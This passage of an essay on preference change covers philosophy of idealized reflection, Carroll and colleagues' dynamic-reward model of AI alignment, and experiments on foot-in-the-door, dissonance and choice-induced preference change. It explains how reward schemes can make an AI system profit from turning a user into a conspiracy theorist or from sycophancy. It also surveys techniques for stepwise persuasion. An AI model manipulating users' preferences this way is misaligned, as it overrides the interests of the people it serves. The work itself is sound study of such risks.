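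Richard Pettigrew gives neither self the whole say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group who must decide together, and he rates each option by a weighted average of the values they give it. Suppose the earlier baker gives the shop 8 and the delivery firm 2. If she keeps the shop, her later self is a little bored with it and gives it 5. If she builds the firm, her later self gives it 9. With a weight of $w$ on the earlier self and $1-w$ on the later one, the averages are

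$$\text{shop} = 8w + 5(1-w) = 5 + 3w, \qquad \text{firm} = 2w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 7w.$$

The shop scores higher if $w$ is above 0.4, and the firm does if it is below. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to set the weights, so the baker gets an answer only after she decides how much her former self should count. The method also assumes that a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another, which is hard to establish when the two care about different things.

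### A fully informed self

If neither actual self has authority, perhaps a better-informed one does. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers developed this idea. If whatever a person wants is good for her, then a harmful drug is good for someone who wants it because she doesn't know its effects. So philosophers asked what she would want if she knew the facts. But facts alone don't tell someone choosing between two films how each would affect her, so she would also have to experience the alternatives and be able to learn from them. That may make her a very different person, whose wants are a poor guide for her actual self. For example, it doesn't much help an uneducated labourer to know that a mathematically trained version of himself loves proving theorems. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton therefore made the informed self an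 adviser, arguing that what is good for a person is what her fully informed self would want her actual self to want.

Connie Rosati attacked such *full-information accounts* in a 1995 paper, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. She argued that a person may not care what her adviser wants. Someone who freely points out her friends' faults may have no empathy, but an adviser would need empathy to fully grasp the friends' discomfort. The person need not follow this adviser any more than someone who hates chocolate must order chocolate pie to please an imaginary chocolate lover. Rosati also doubted that the adviser could exist. Only one sort of person can fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and only a different sort can fully appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could become either sort would have no settled personality on which to base a preference between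 the two lives. Norlin thinks this raises hard problems but does not prove that the adviser is impossible.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* outlines Sobel's argument, in which the adviser learns about possible lives by living them one after another. If she remembers each life, the order matters, because someone who has spent twenty years running a delivery firm won't experience a corner bakery as a newcomer would. This makes it hard for the adviser to correct for the order in which the baker met her options, since she has the same problem. If she forgets each life before the next begins, she comes to every one fresh, but she ends up with verdicts from different points of view and no agreed way to combine them.

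Defenders have replied by lowering the standard the adviser must meet. Gwern thinks Sobel's argument fails if the adviser may sometimes be wrong. One reader of the outline added that if some informed selves recommend one life and others another, the two lives may be incomparable. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing, which might satisfy even Rosati. Rosati also complained that these accounts tie people to their current motives when they may want to become someone else. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that a person's ideals are among her motives.

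A more modest adviser could still warn someone off the drug, or tell the baker that she had underestimated her loan repayments. But the baker may know everything about shops and vans and still be torn between them. Defenders of full-information accounts must also explain why more information should give the adviser any authority. David Enoch, in a 2005 paper that Gwern quotes, compared this kind of idealizing to looking after a watch. People keep the battery charged so that the watch shows the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were by definition whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong. On full-information accounts, things are good for a person because her informed self prefers them, so defenders can't justify the extra information by saying that it brings her closer to an independent truth about what is good.

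### Where reflection leads

Carlsmith examined the general form of this view, which says that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some ideal process of reflection. The view had been his best guess about the nature of value. AI developers who appeal to what users would endorse "on reflection" rely on a similar idea.

To have full information, Carlsmith would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines meeting a version of himself with such a brain, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe cannot explain the reasons to an ordinary human. Carlsmith is drawn to a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity". Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious or has become an alien whose views have no authority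 over him.

Carlsmith assumes that people's desires, habits and principles conflict, and that people reflect to work out what their values are. On this view, a person's values are not stored in one place in the brain, like a robot's instruction to make paperclips, so we can't simply add knowledge and hold the values fixed. We also can't tell whether reflection has gone wrong by checking whether it changed the person's values.

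The result may also depend on the order in which a person reads and experiences things. In Carlsmith's example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. Even someone who would eventually read every book and try every experience might end up with different values depending on which came first. List proved something similar for linked propositions when a person's starting views conflict. Carlsmith raises this effect of order as a possibility for values in general and does not estimate how common it is.

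He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her, and has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. After reading it, she would say that it does. She could rely on the kind of reflection she trusts now, but she may be torn about which kind to trust, or may trust a method that would lock in a mistake. If she asks which method a wiser version of herself would choose, she first has to say what makes that version wiser.

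More checking does not solve the problem. Carlsmith considers defining his values as whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that another ten copies approved each step after a thousand years of their own. He then wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. This need not matter in practice, because a procedure can be worth following if it is better than the available alternatives. It does matter if the procedure is supposed to define what is good for him, since wherever he stops, further checking might have found a mistake. The same is true of the baker's twelve careful approvals, which involved far less checking.

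These worries would shrink if people who avoid obvious blunders ended up with similar values whatever they read first, and if further thought eventually stopped changing those values. Carlsmith takes this hope seriously but leaves the question open. He points out that even partial agreement would be useful. It seems unlikely that many of his plausible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats. Doing either would then be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagreed about much else.

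Suppose the baker could think through her two years in a hundred different orders, sometimes starting with the accounts and sometimes with the bench. If she regretted the $120,000 loan in ninety-five of them but was evenly split over the shop, a friend could reasonably tell her the loan was a mistake, but would be making up an answer if they told her she should have kept the shop.

When reflection gives no answer, Carlsmith thinks a person has to choose, and that she partly creates herself by choosing. A friend was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith replied that the friend was free to reject that self. Imagined selves can advise us, but we decide which to listen to. This view is appealing, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the baker's two selves, because the woman who would now choose is the one whose standards two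 years of suggestions may have changed.

### Whether the change was legitimate

A judge who cannot choose between the two selves can still examine how one became the other. A method of persuasion is suspicious if it would have worked for any message. If an orator can convince a crowd of anything, the crowd is probably not responding to his reasons. Carlsmith discusses this test and finds exceptions in both directions. People become attached to whatever town and family they grow up in, and hardly anyone calls that brainwashing. The egoist novel may persuade only because of its content, yet the altruist could still see it as an attack on her values.

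Shemmer offers another test, using the example of an informed adviser who has gone through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require, and who now wants his actual self to convert too. Shemmer argues that the adviser should give this advice only if someone the actual self has good reason to trust could, at least in principle, see why it was justified, and that otherwise the advice is an imposition.

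Each of the baker's twelve suggestions passes Shemmer's test. Her sister could have seen the point of the van, for example. But some of the reasons were reasons only because of earlier steps, such as the counter's small share of sales, which led her to close it on weekdays. Requiring every reason to make sense by the baseline's standards would rule out step 10, but also much of what the music student learns. A better test may be whether the person would have agreed to the overall direction. A teacher could have told the student at the outset where the class was meant to lead, and she would still have enrolled, whereas the baker would have turned down a delivery firm. This test is still imperfect because it relies on the earlier self, who, as Paul pointed out, may not understand what she is refusing.

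### A formal model in which preferences change

The standard mathematical model of an AI system that acts over time is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each move and stays the same throughout. The system looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

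Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's action $a_t$ can change both the outside world $s$ and the person's state of mind:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

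Two versions of the same person can score the same action differently, so a designer has to decide whose score the system should maximize. In the simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

| Who is scoring | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
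|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | +100 |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose scores count. Under *real-time reward*, the Bob who lives through each moment scores it. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 once and +100 nine times, for a total of 800. Even over three steps, influencing him scores higher, by 100 to 30. They also proved that when there are two states of mind and the change can't be reversed, a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by changing the person if the changed person can give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged one. The loss from changing the person is limited, but the gain continues at every later step. They argue that training recommender systems to maximize engagement over time comes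 close to optimizing real-time reward.

Under *final reward*, the last Bob scores everything. Influence then scores higher than inaction even in a single step, because the new Bob gives it +100, while the original Bob would have given inaction only +10. Developers usually train chatbots by having people compare finished answers and teaching the system to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward and may help explain sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

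Under *initial reward*, the original Bob scores everything, and the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it keeps him one, and if he somehow recovers, it pulls him back. Serving the initial self does not always preserve him. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he finds that he hates the life. The system keeps encouraging him because it still uses the scores of the earlier Derek, who wanted to be a poet.

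Designers could instead use the preferences Bob would have had without the system, as Carroll and others did in a 2022 simulation of recommenders. This allows his preferences to change naturally, but the system no longer tries to help him develop better ones than he would have alone. *Myopic reward* counts only the next step. It leaves the original Bob alone, since he would score the first conspiracy theory at −100, but it can favour clickbait, which gets a click now and loses trust later. It gives even less protection where people approve every step. The baker liked each suggestion at the time, so a system that always proposed whatever she would like best next could have led her to the same delivery firm.

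*ParetoUD*, which Carroll and colleagues proposed themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. The system may follow a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This permits influence that all the person's possible selves welcome. In Bob's case it permits no influence, because his original self objects to every conspiracy theory.

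That sounds right for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa, and she does not want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she has energy and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired and will not welcome them. Under ParetoUD, the trainer does not nudge her. Any rule based only on the scores and how they change must treat her and Bob alike, so anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the other system should leave Bob alone must be relying on something else.

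Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases. For example, their model doesn't directly record how people feel about changes in their own preferences, and it requires knowing what would have happened if the system had done nothing. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends who are changing, usually in acceptable ways, without a theory of which self's preferences should take priority.

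### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want and that this is not bad in itself. They find ParetoUD too conservative because it would often recommend doing nothing. They would limit how a system may change a person over time, rather than choose a snapshot of her preferences to satisfy. The last column applies their five constraints to the baker.

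| Constraint | What it requires | What it might mean for the baker |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values do not stay in conflict for long | Point out that café orders are crowding out the neighbourhood shop |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she would not much prefer a readily available alternative | Ask the owner of the delivery firm |
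| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within set limits of where they would otherwise have gone | Compare her with a baker who had different help or none |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow | Correct a hopeful forecast before she borrows |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Suggest keeping the lease and delaying the loan |

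Under reflective endorsement, the person's final preferences decide whether she went astray, so self-ratification is a problem here too. Inner coherence protects her only partly, because the conflict between the shop and the cafés disappears once she stops caring about the shop.

Bounded influence comes closer to what the baker needed. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance, at time $t$, between the preferences she is expected to have with the assistant and those she would have under some reference policy. Kanwal and Tran set two limits:

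$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \leq B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Delta_t \leq \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t.$$

They describe the second as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her values have moved in total by any given time. That suits the problem well, because many tiny shifts would eventually reach the limit even if each was too small to notice. The first limit is odder because it adds up the monthly distances, so a lesson she learns early uses up more of the allowance than the same lesson learned late. If her preferences shift by 1 unit in the first month and stay there for two years, the total is 24. A shift twice as large that lasts only for the final year also adds up to 24.

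Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch, without experiments, and leave others to choose the distance measure, the limits and the reference policy. The reference policy may be the hardest to choose. They suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no teaching, and they admit that a no-intervention baseline works badly when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. The baker could be compared with a woman who had no help, one who saw a consultant on Tuesdays, or one whose assistant kept asking about the bench. Each would give a different distance, and choosing one would already decide a good deal about which of her changes were her own.

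## Experiments on small requests that lead to larger ones

Measuring how far her assistant's suggestions moved the baker requires knowing what she would have done without them. Psychologists have made this kind of comparison in a simpler case since the 1960s. They make a small request to some randomly chosen participants, and later make the same larger request to all participants. If agreeing to the small request makes people more likely to agree to the larger one, psychologists call this a *foot-in-the-door effect*.

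### The two experiments of 1966

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the first two tests in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). For one, they chose 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California, from the telephone directory. Most of the women received a first call. Three days later, a caller who said he was from a consumers' group asked all 156 to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

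| First call | Agreed to the inventory |
|---|---|
| Caller asked her to answer some questions about household soaps and, if she agreed, asked them | 52.8% |
| Caller asked the same but only noted that she was willing | 33.3% |
| Caller described his organization and asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| No first call | 22% |

The second experiment, the famous one, had 105 women and 7 men. Researchers went door to door with one of four small requests, asking people to either put up a three-inch sign or sign a petition, about either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request, if any, each household had received, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. Among people first asked to put up the small safe-driving sign, 76 percent agreed, compared with about 47 percent in the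 other three groups and fewer than 20 percent of people who had no earlier visit.

Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a textbook publisher's close reading of the paper, includes a detail that most retellings omit. Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had approached with a small request, including those who refused it. In the telephone experiment, about a third of the women refused to answer the questions, and none of them later agreed to the inventory. So among the women who agreed to answer questions, roughly 79 percent later agreed to let the men go through their cupboards.

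That 79 percent can't fairly be compared with the 22 percent who agreed without a first call. Women who will answer a stranger's questions about soap are probably more obliging to begin with, and the 22 percent come from a group that still includes the unobliging ones. Freedman and Fraser kept the comparison fair by counting everybody, which some later researchers did not do.

### How large the effect is

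Few of the later experiments came near these figures. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) pooled the published studies and found that, under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving a small first request and agreeing to the large one was 0.17. If about half of all people agree, that means 58.5 percent agree after a small first request and 41.5 percent agree without one. The correlation was about 0.32 in the telephone experiment and at least 0.56 in the roadside sign experiment. In another pooled analysis, Arthur Beaman and colleagues (1983) found that nearly half the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

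Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, repeated the household inventory experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, making a small request first increased compliance with the larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it did so in neither country, and compliance had fallen generally. These results may reflect reluctance to let strangers into one's home more than the effect of small requests, since hardly anyone now would let in six unknown men after a phone call.

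The opposite order, a large request followed by a smaller one, has held up better. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people who turn down a very large request become more willing to grant a smaller one. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a repeat with 410 people on the University of Cologne campus that produced almost the same pattern 45 years later. So an assistant that suggested a fleet of vans, was refused, and then suggested one van might be as likely to get approval as an assistant that started with smaller suggestions.

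### When it disappears or reverses

Dillard and colleagues found that the technique works only when the request is *prosocial*, meaning that it serves a good cause or helps somebody. The delay between the two requests did not change the average effect.

The effect of waiting depends on who is asking. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) made a large request of people who had already granted a small one. The large request came either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. In three of the four combinations, more people agreed than in a control group that heard only the large request. When the same person asked immediately, fewer agreed than in the control group.

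An assistant is in that position, since it is always the same requester and rarely leaves a gap between suggestions. This result is therefore evidence against this report's opening guess that rapid suggestions lead people further. But it may not apply if the person sees the next suggestion as more of the same help rather than a new demand. In one version of the technique, the large request continues the small one, as when a surveyor asks one question and then asks whether the person would mind a few more. This version has often worked even with the same requester and no pause.

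The effect also depends on the person being asked. In *Implicit theories and compliance with the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek (2007) reported a series of studies with 698 students. Students who thought personality can change showed the effect when the requests were fairly difficult, while those who thought it fixed showed it when the requests were easy. Gamian-Wilk and Lachowicz-Tabaczek attributed this to how hard each group expected the requests to be and how much they expected to give up by agreeing. Their explanation is plausible, but the average effect is small and appears or disappears depending on the requester, the topic, the country and the listener's beliefs about personality, so it is hard to use for predicting what any one person will do.

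### What the first "yes" changes

Freedman and Fraser suspected that a woman who has helped once starts to see herself as the kind of person who does such things. The psychologist Daryl Bem later built this idea into a general theory of *self-perception*, in which people often have only a faint sense of their own attitudes and infer them from what they do. If the theory is right, the baker who supplied two cafés concluded from loading the van that she was a wholesaler, and her standard had changed by the time she judged the next six cafés.

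Some of the evidence fits the idea that agreeing to a small request changes how people see themselves. In the roadside experiment, people who had first been asked to sign a petition about the beauty of California were more than twice as likely to accept an ugly sign about driving two weeks later. A stranger made the second request, so they had no need to look consistent to anyone. Dillard and colleagues also found that the effect depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive. This makes sense if a person who was paid can explain her agreement by the money and need not revise her view of herself.

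Other evidence fits the theory less well. Dolinski (2009) pointed out that the theory leaves out what happens in the days between the two requests. In two studies he showed that people ordinarily face several requests a day and grant some and refuse others. It is hard to see why one conversation about soap should settle a woman's idea of herself if she refuses other requests in the days that follow. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) asked some undergraduates to sign a letter to the president urging aid for the homeless, and days later telephoned to ask for help with a food drive. The usual effect appeared only among students who had a clear idea of who they were. One might have expected the reverse, because someone unsure of who she is has more to learn from what she does.

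The rival explanations are that people want to be consistent, or to look it, and that they feel bound to honour a first agreement as a commitment. The telephone experiment is evidence against a simple version of the commitment explanation. Women who only agreed to answer questions had committed themselves as fully as the women who then answered them, yet 33 percent of the first group accepted the inventory, compared with 53 percent of the second. With groups of that size, 33 percent is not clearly different from the 28 percent acceptance among women who had only heard about the organization. Carrying out the first request seems to have mattered more than agreeing to it. If so, a suggestion the baker accepts in a chat window but never carries out should do little to prepare her for the next one, while putting a van on the street should do a lot.

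Researchers have not settled on one explanation, and several may be true of different people. Which one applies makes a large practical difference, because a person whose view of herself has changed will carry that view to the next adviser, while a person who is only keeping up appearances can stop when the requester leaves.

### Whether freely agreeing changes what people think

Research on *cognitive dissonance* examines attitudes more directly. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find conflicting thoughts unpleasant and relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. In the standard test, called *induced compliance*, a student writes an essay supporting a policy she opposes. She has an excuse if the experimenter made her write it, but not if she agreed freely, in which case she should come to favor the policy. The theory is alarming when applied to the baker because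 it implies that approving suggestions freely is what changes her.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of this prediction, reported in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, who had found a very large effect (2.4 standard deviations) with ten students in each group. The new study recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and followed a plan that reviewers had approved before data collection.

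At most of the universities, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. Students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, supposedly for a committee that would decide the matter. One group wrote in favour of the policy after the experimenter reminded them that it was entirely up to them and had them sign a form. A second group also wrote in favour, but the experimenter just told them to begin. A third group, also reminded of their freedom, suggested other topics for future committees. All scales in the table run from 1 to 9, and the last column covers students who had also given their opinion in an earlier session.

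| Group | Felt free to decline | Support for the policy afterwards | Change since the earlier session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay for the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Essay for the policy, told to begin | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Neutral essay, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The reminder made students feel much freer, but it had no effect on their opinions. The difference between the two groups that argued for the policy was −0.03 standard deviations, opposite to the predicted direction. Arguing for the policy did have an effect, of 0.26 standard deviations compared with writing the neutral essay. This was only half a point on a nine-point scale, and the average student remained firmly against paying more, but the effect is notable for five minutes' writing.

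In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) responded to critics, including leading dissonance researchers. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones had objected that students who were told to begin still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt responsible and changed their minds. Sleegers and colleagues replied that nine earlier studies had reported even more felt freedom in the corresponding group, and that researchers had read those studies as support for the theory. Another team reanalysed the data and found that among students who argued for the policy, those who felt freer had changed their views more. This is the critics' best point, but it is a correlation. Students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel less free during the task and be less willing to change their minds.

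Critics also blamed the length of the essays and the pandemic, since students might have attributed their discomfort to masks and distancing. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested* adds that the published study mentions no pilot test. Sleegers and colleagues noted that a distraction strong enough to cancel the effect of choice should have cancelled the effect of the essay too. They also surveyed 104 earlier studies of the same design and found an average of about 17 people per group. Detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology takes about 86 per group, and none of those studies had that many.

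Festinger's theory may still be right. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the others, as he would have predicted. But the more uncomfortable ones ended up less favourable to the policy, contrary to his theory. A more ordinary explanation is that people who spend time thinking up reasons find some of them convincing. Other experiments test the separate question of whether choosing an option makes people like it more.

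In a chain of approved suggestions, the better-supported danger is therefore that thinking up reasons for a step makes a person favor it more. The baker had a reason for each of her twelve steps. If thinking up three arguments for higher fees can soften the view of a student who hates them, thinking up an argument for a van may make it more appealing to someone who had no objection to one. An assistant that asked her to justify every acceptance, to make her reflect, might instead lead her to accept the next steps a little more readily.

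### Rising by degrees

Foot-in-the-door experiments use two requests, a small one and then a larger one. Fewer experiments use many small steps, like those in the examples of the self-torturer's dial and the baker's table.

Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman compared gradual with sudden change in *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009). Their participants acted as watchdogs over another person's estimates of how much money was in a jar of coins. Some watchdogs saw the estimates rise gradually from round to round, while others saw honest estimates for a while and then a sudden jump to the inflated level. In four experiments, people were more willing to let inflated estimates pass when the inflation had been gradual. Gino and Bazerman concluded that at least part of the effect came from a failure to notice the change. The watchdogs' standards may also have changed, because someone who has just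 approved one estimate may use it to judge the next. Showing watchdogs the first round's estimate again at the end would help to separate the two explanations. Surprise would suggest that they had lost track of the increase, and indifference that their standard had shifted.

Of the classic experiments, this one is closest to the numerical model of approved steps. But Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The coin-jar experiments were not among the disputed work. Still, a second laboratory should replicate a result this important with a larger sample, and until then it is better to treat it as a promising lead.

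Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the usual illustration of escalation. In the first, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to punish another man's mistakes with electric shocks, which were fake. The machine had 30 switches, rising from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Twenty-six of the men, or 65 percent, went to the last switch. The experiment cannot show what the small steps contributed, because there was no group with larger ones. They may have drawn the men on, since a man who has just given 195 volts can't easily explain why he won't give 210. But the men could see the voltages and warning labels the whole time, unlike someone turning a dial whose settings feel the same.

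Dominic Packer pooled several of Milgram's experiments in 2008 and found that participants were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out. His cries of pain grew worse after that, but they didn't produce a similar rise in refusals. In 2009, Jerry Burger ran a modern version that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. He found 70 percent of participants ready to continue, compared with 82.5 percent in Milgram's comparable experiment. People taking a series of small steps seem to look for an event that gives them a reason to reconsider, and they tend to keep going if they pass it. The baker's plan had a few such events, the clearest being the $120,000 loan, but her other steps were more like another small increase in voltage.

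In the *low-ball procedure*, the request stays the same, but the person learns after agreeing that it is more burdensome than it seemed. Cialdini and colleagues tested this in 1978 by inviting students to take part in an experiment. When the caller first mentioned that it began at seven in the morning, 31 percent agreed. When he mentioned the hour only after they had said yes, 56 percent still agreed, and nearly all of them turned up. Burger and Caputo (2015) noted that textbooks present the technique as robust although some studies find no effect, and that nobody had pooled the evidence before their meta-analysis.

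The students stuck with their first yes even after the facts it was based on no longer held. Something similar could happen, without anyone intending to deceive, if an assistant helps a person decide on a website before either of them has looked up the monthly fee. This case doesn't exactly fit any of the four routes, because in those the terms on which she judges each step stay the same. It does suggest that an approval should lapse when the terms change.

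### A chatbot that began with a star rating

Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, tested the technique with a bank's customer-service chatbot, which they built on IBM Watson Assistant, a commercial service for interpreting typed language. They recruited German users through Facebook groups, and each participant asked the chatbot whether a debit card would work in the United States. At the end, the chatbot asked the participant to fill in a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. In half of the conditions, it first asked for a rating of one to five stars. Independently of this, some participants used a more humanlike version that called itself Alex, said "I", asked how they were and responded to the answer.

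The share of people who agreed to the questionnaire was 63 percent with neither feature, 77 percent with the star rating alone, 84 percent with the human touches alone, and 95 percent with both. Adam and colleagues had expected the star rating to work better on people who felt they were dealing with someone, but they found no sign that it did. They took this to mean that users were being consistent for their own sake and not for the chatbot's, though 153 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

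The result for the star rating is less certain than the percentages suggest. Of the 179 people who finished and passed the attention checks, Adam and colleagues dropped 22 because they had declined to give a rating. Researchers often do this because the foot-in-the-door effect is supposed to depend on people agreeing to the small request. But only the groups with a star rating could lose their least obliging members this way. Suppose that half of the 179 were in those groups, and that the 22 would all have refused the questionnaire, like the women in Palo Alto who refused the questions about soap. Then about 65 percent of everyone who got the small request would have agreed to the large one, against about 74 percent of those who did not get it, and the technique would have lowered compliance. The true figure for those who got the small request is probably between 65 percent and the reported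 figure, since some people who skip a rating might still help with a survey. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the technique raised or lowered compliance.

The human touches do not have this problem, and their effect was larger. If this carries over to present assistants, a friendly manner may do more than a clever order of requests to get a person to agree to the next one. However, Adam and colleagues' chatbot followed a fixed script, whereas an assistant built on a language model can fit each proposal to what the person has just said. Experiments on persuasion by language models mostly test arguments rather than sequences of requests, so they add little to what this study found about the foot-in-the-door technique.

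### From favours to suggestions

In nearly all of these experiments, the person who agrees is doing the requester a favour, whereas the baker's AI assistant offered to help her. That difference may be decisive, because Dillard and colleagues found that the effect depends on a prosocial topic, and buying a van for her own firm is not prosocial. If the first yes works by making people think of themselves as helpful, there is no reason to expect it to work on the baker, although the same process might lead her to think of herself as ambitious.

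The experiments also leave open what happens over many steps. Suppose that each acceptance raised the chance of the next from 41.5 to 58.5 percent, as a correlation of 0.17 would imply. The chance of twelve acceptances in a row would then rise from about 1 in 38,000 to about 1 in 900. A weak effect at each step would make a long chain over forty times more likely, but such chains would still be rare unless the suggestions were good enough to be accepted anyway. This calculation also assumes that the effect repeats at full strength eleven times. Two-step experiments can't show whether it grows, wears off, or turns into the irritation that Chartrand and colleagues observed.

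A woman on the telephone in 1966 had a few seconds to answer a polite stranger. Stepwise endorsement involves more than that, since the baker thought about each step before approving it. Time to think might weaken the effect, or it might give her the reasons that moved the essay writers. Freedman and Fraser's main measure also left out endpoint endorsement, because it recorded who would let the men in but not whether those women, on reflection, wanted six strangers going through their household products.

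## Experiments on how choosing and the order of reflection change judgement

Thinking about each step protects the baker only if approving a step doesn't change her tastes and the order in which she considers the steps doesn't change her judgements. Psychologists and philosophers have tested both conditions, mostly in experiments with one or two steps.

### Liking what one has chosen

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the *free-choice paradigm*. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes a person like it more, an effect called *choice-induced preference change*.

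Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings could move apart this way even if nobody's preferences changed, because a rating measures liking imperfectly and a later choice gives more information about what the person likes. Suppose Anna and Beth each rate two posters out of ten.

| | True liking, A and B | First ratings | Choice | Second ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
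| Anna | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | A | 6 and 4 |
| Beth | 4 and 6 | 5 and 5 | B | 4 and 6 |

Each first rating was off by one point, which made the posters look equally good. Each woman then chose the poster she had preferred all along, and her second ratings were more accurate. The gap between the chosen and rejected posters grew from 0 to 2 points, although neither woman had changed her mind.

Researchers can correct for this by asking a second group to give both sets of ratings before choosing. Anna and Beth would produce the same gap of 2 points in that group, so only a larger gap among people who made their choice after the first rating and before the second counts as an effect of choosing. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) found that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong as stated, though it holds in one particular case. So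 the older experiments still have some value, but without such a control group they can't show how much of the gap came from the choice.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments that remove the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. Another design prevents people's preferences from guiding the choice. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues led people to believe that they were subliminally choosing between holiday destinations, and in 2012 they reported an effect on ratings two to three years later. However, the experiment in *Does choice change preferences*, which used real incentives, found no support for an effect of merely choosing.

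If the effect is real, the baker would have valued the van slightly more after buying it, and the coffee machine and three tables slightly less after passing them over. That could make her less likely to return to that plan while it was still open. But her standard changes only if she comes to care more about deliveries and less about neighbours, and asking people to rate posters or holidays twice can't show that. The experiments also use pairs that people like about equally, where a small shift is enough to separate them, whereas the baker had never been nearly indifferent between a corner shop and a delivery firm.

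### Defending an answer one never gave

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes showed them the other face as if they had chosen it. People often missed the swap and explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Researchers call this *choice blindness* and have since found it in supermarket taste tests and in financial decisions. In some later experiments, people became more likely to choose the face they had wrongly been told they preferred. Chen and Risen's objection does not apply here, because a choice that someone never made can't reveal what she liked all along.

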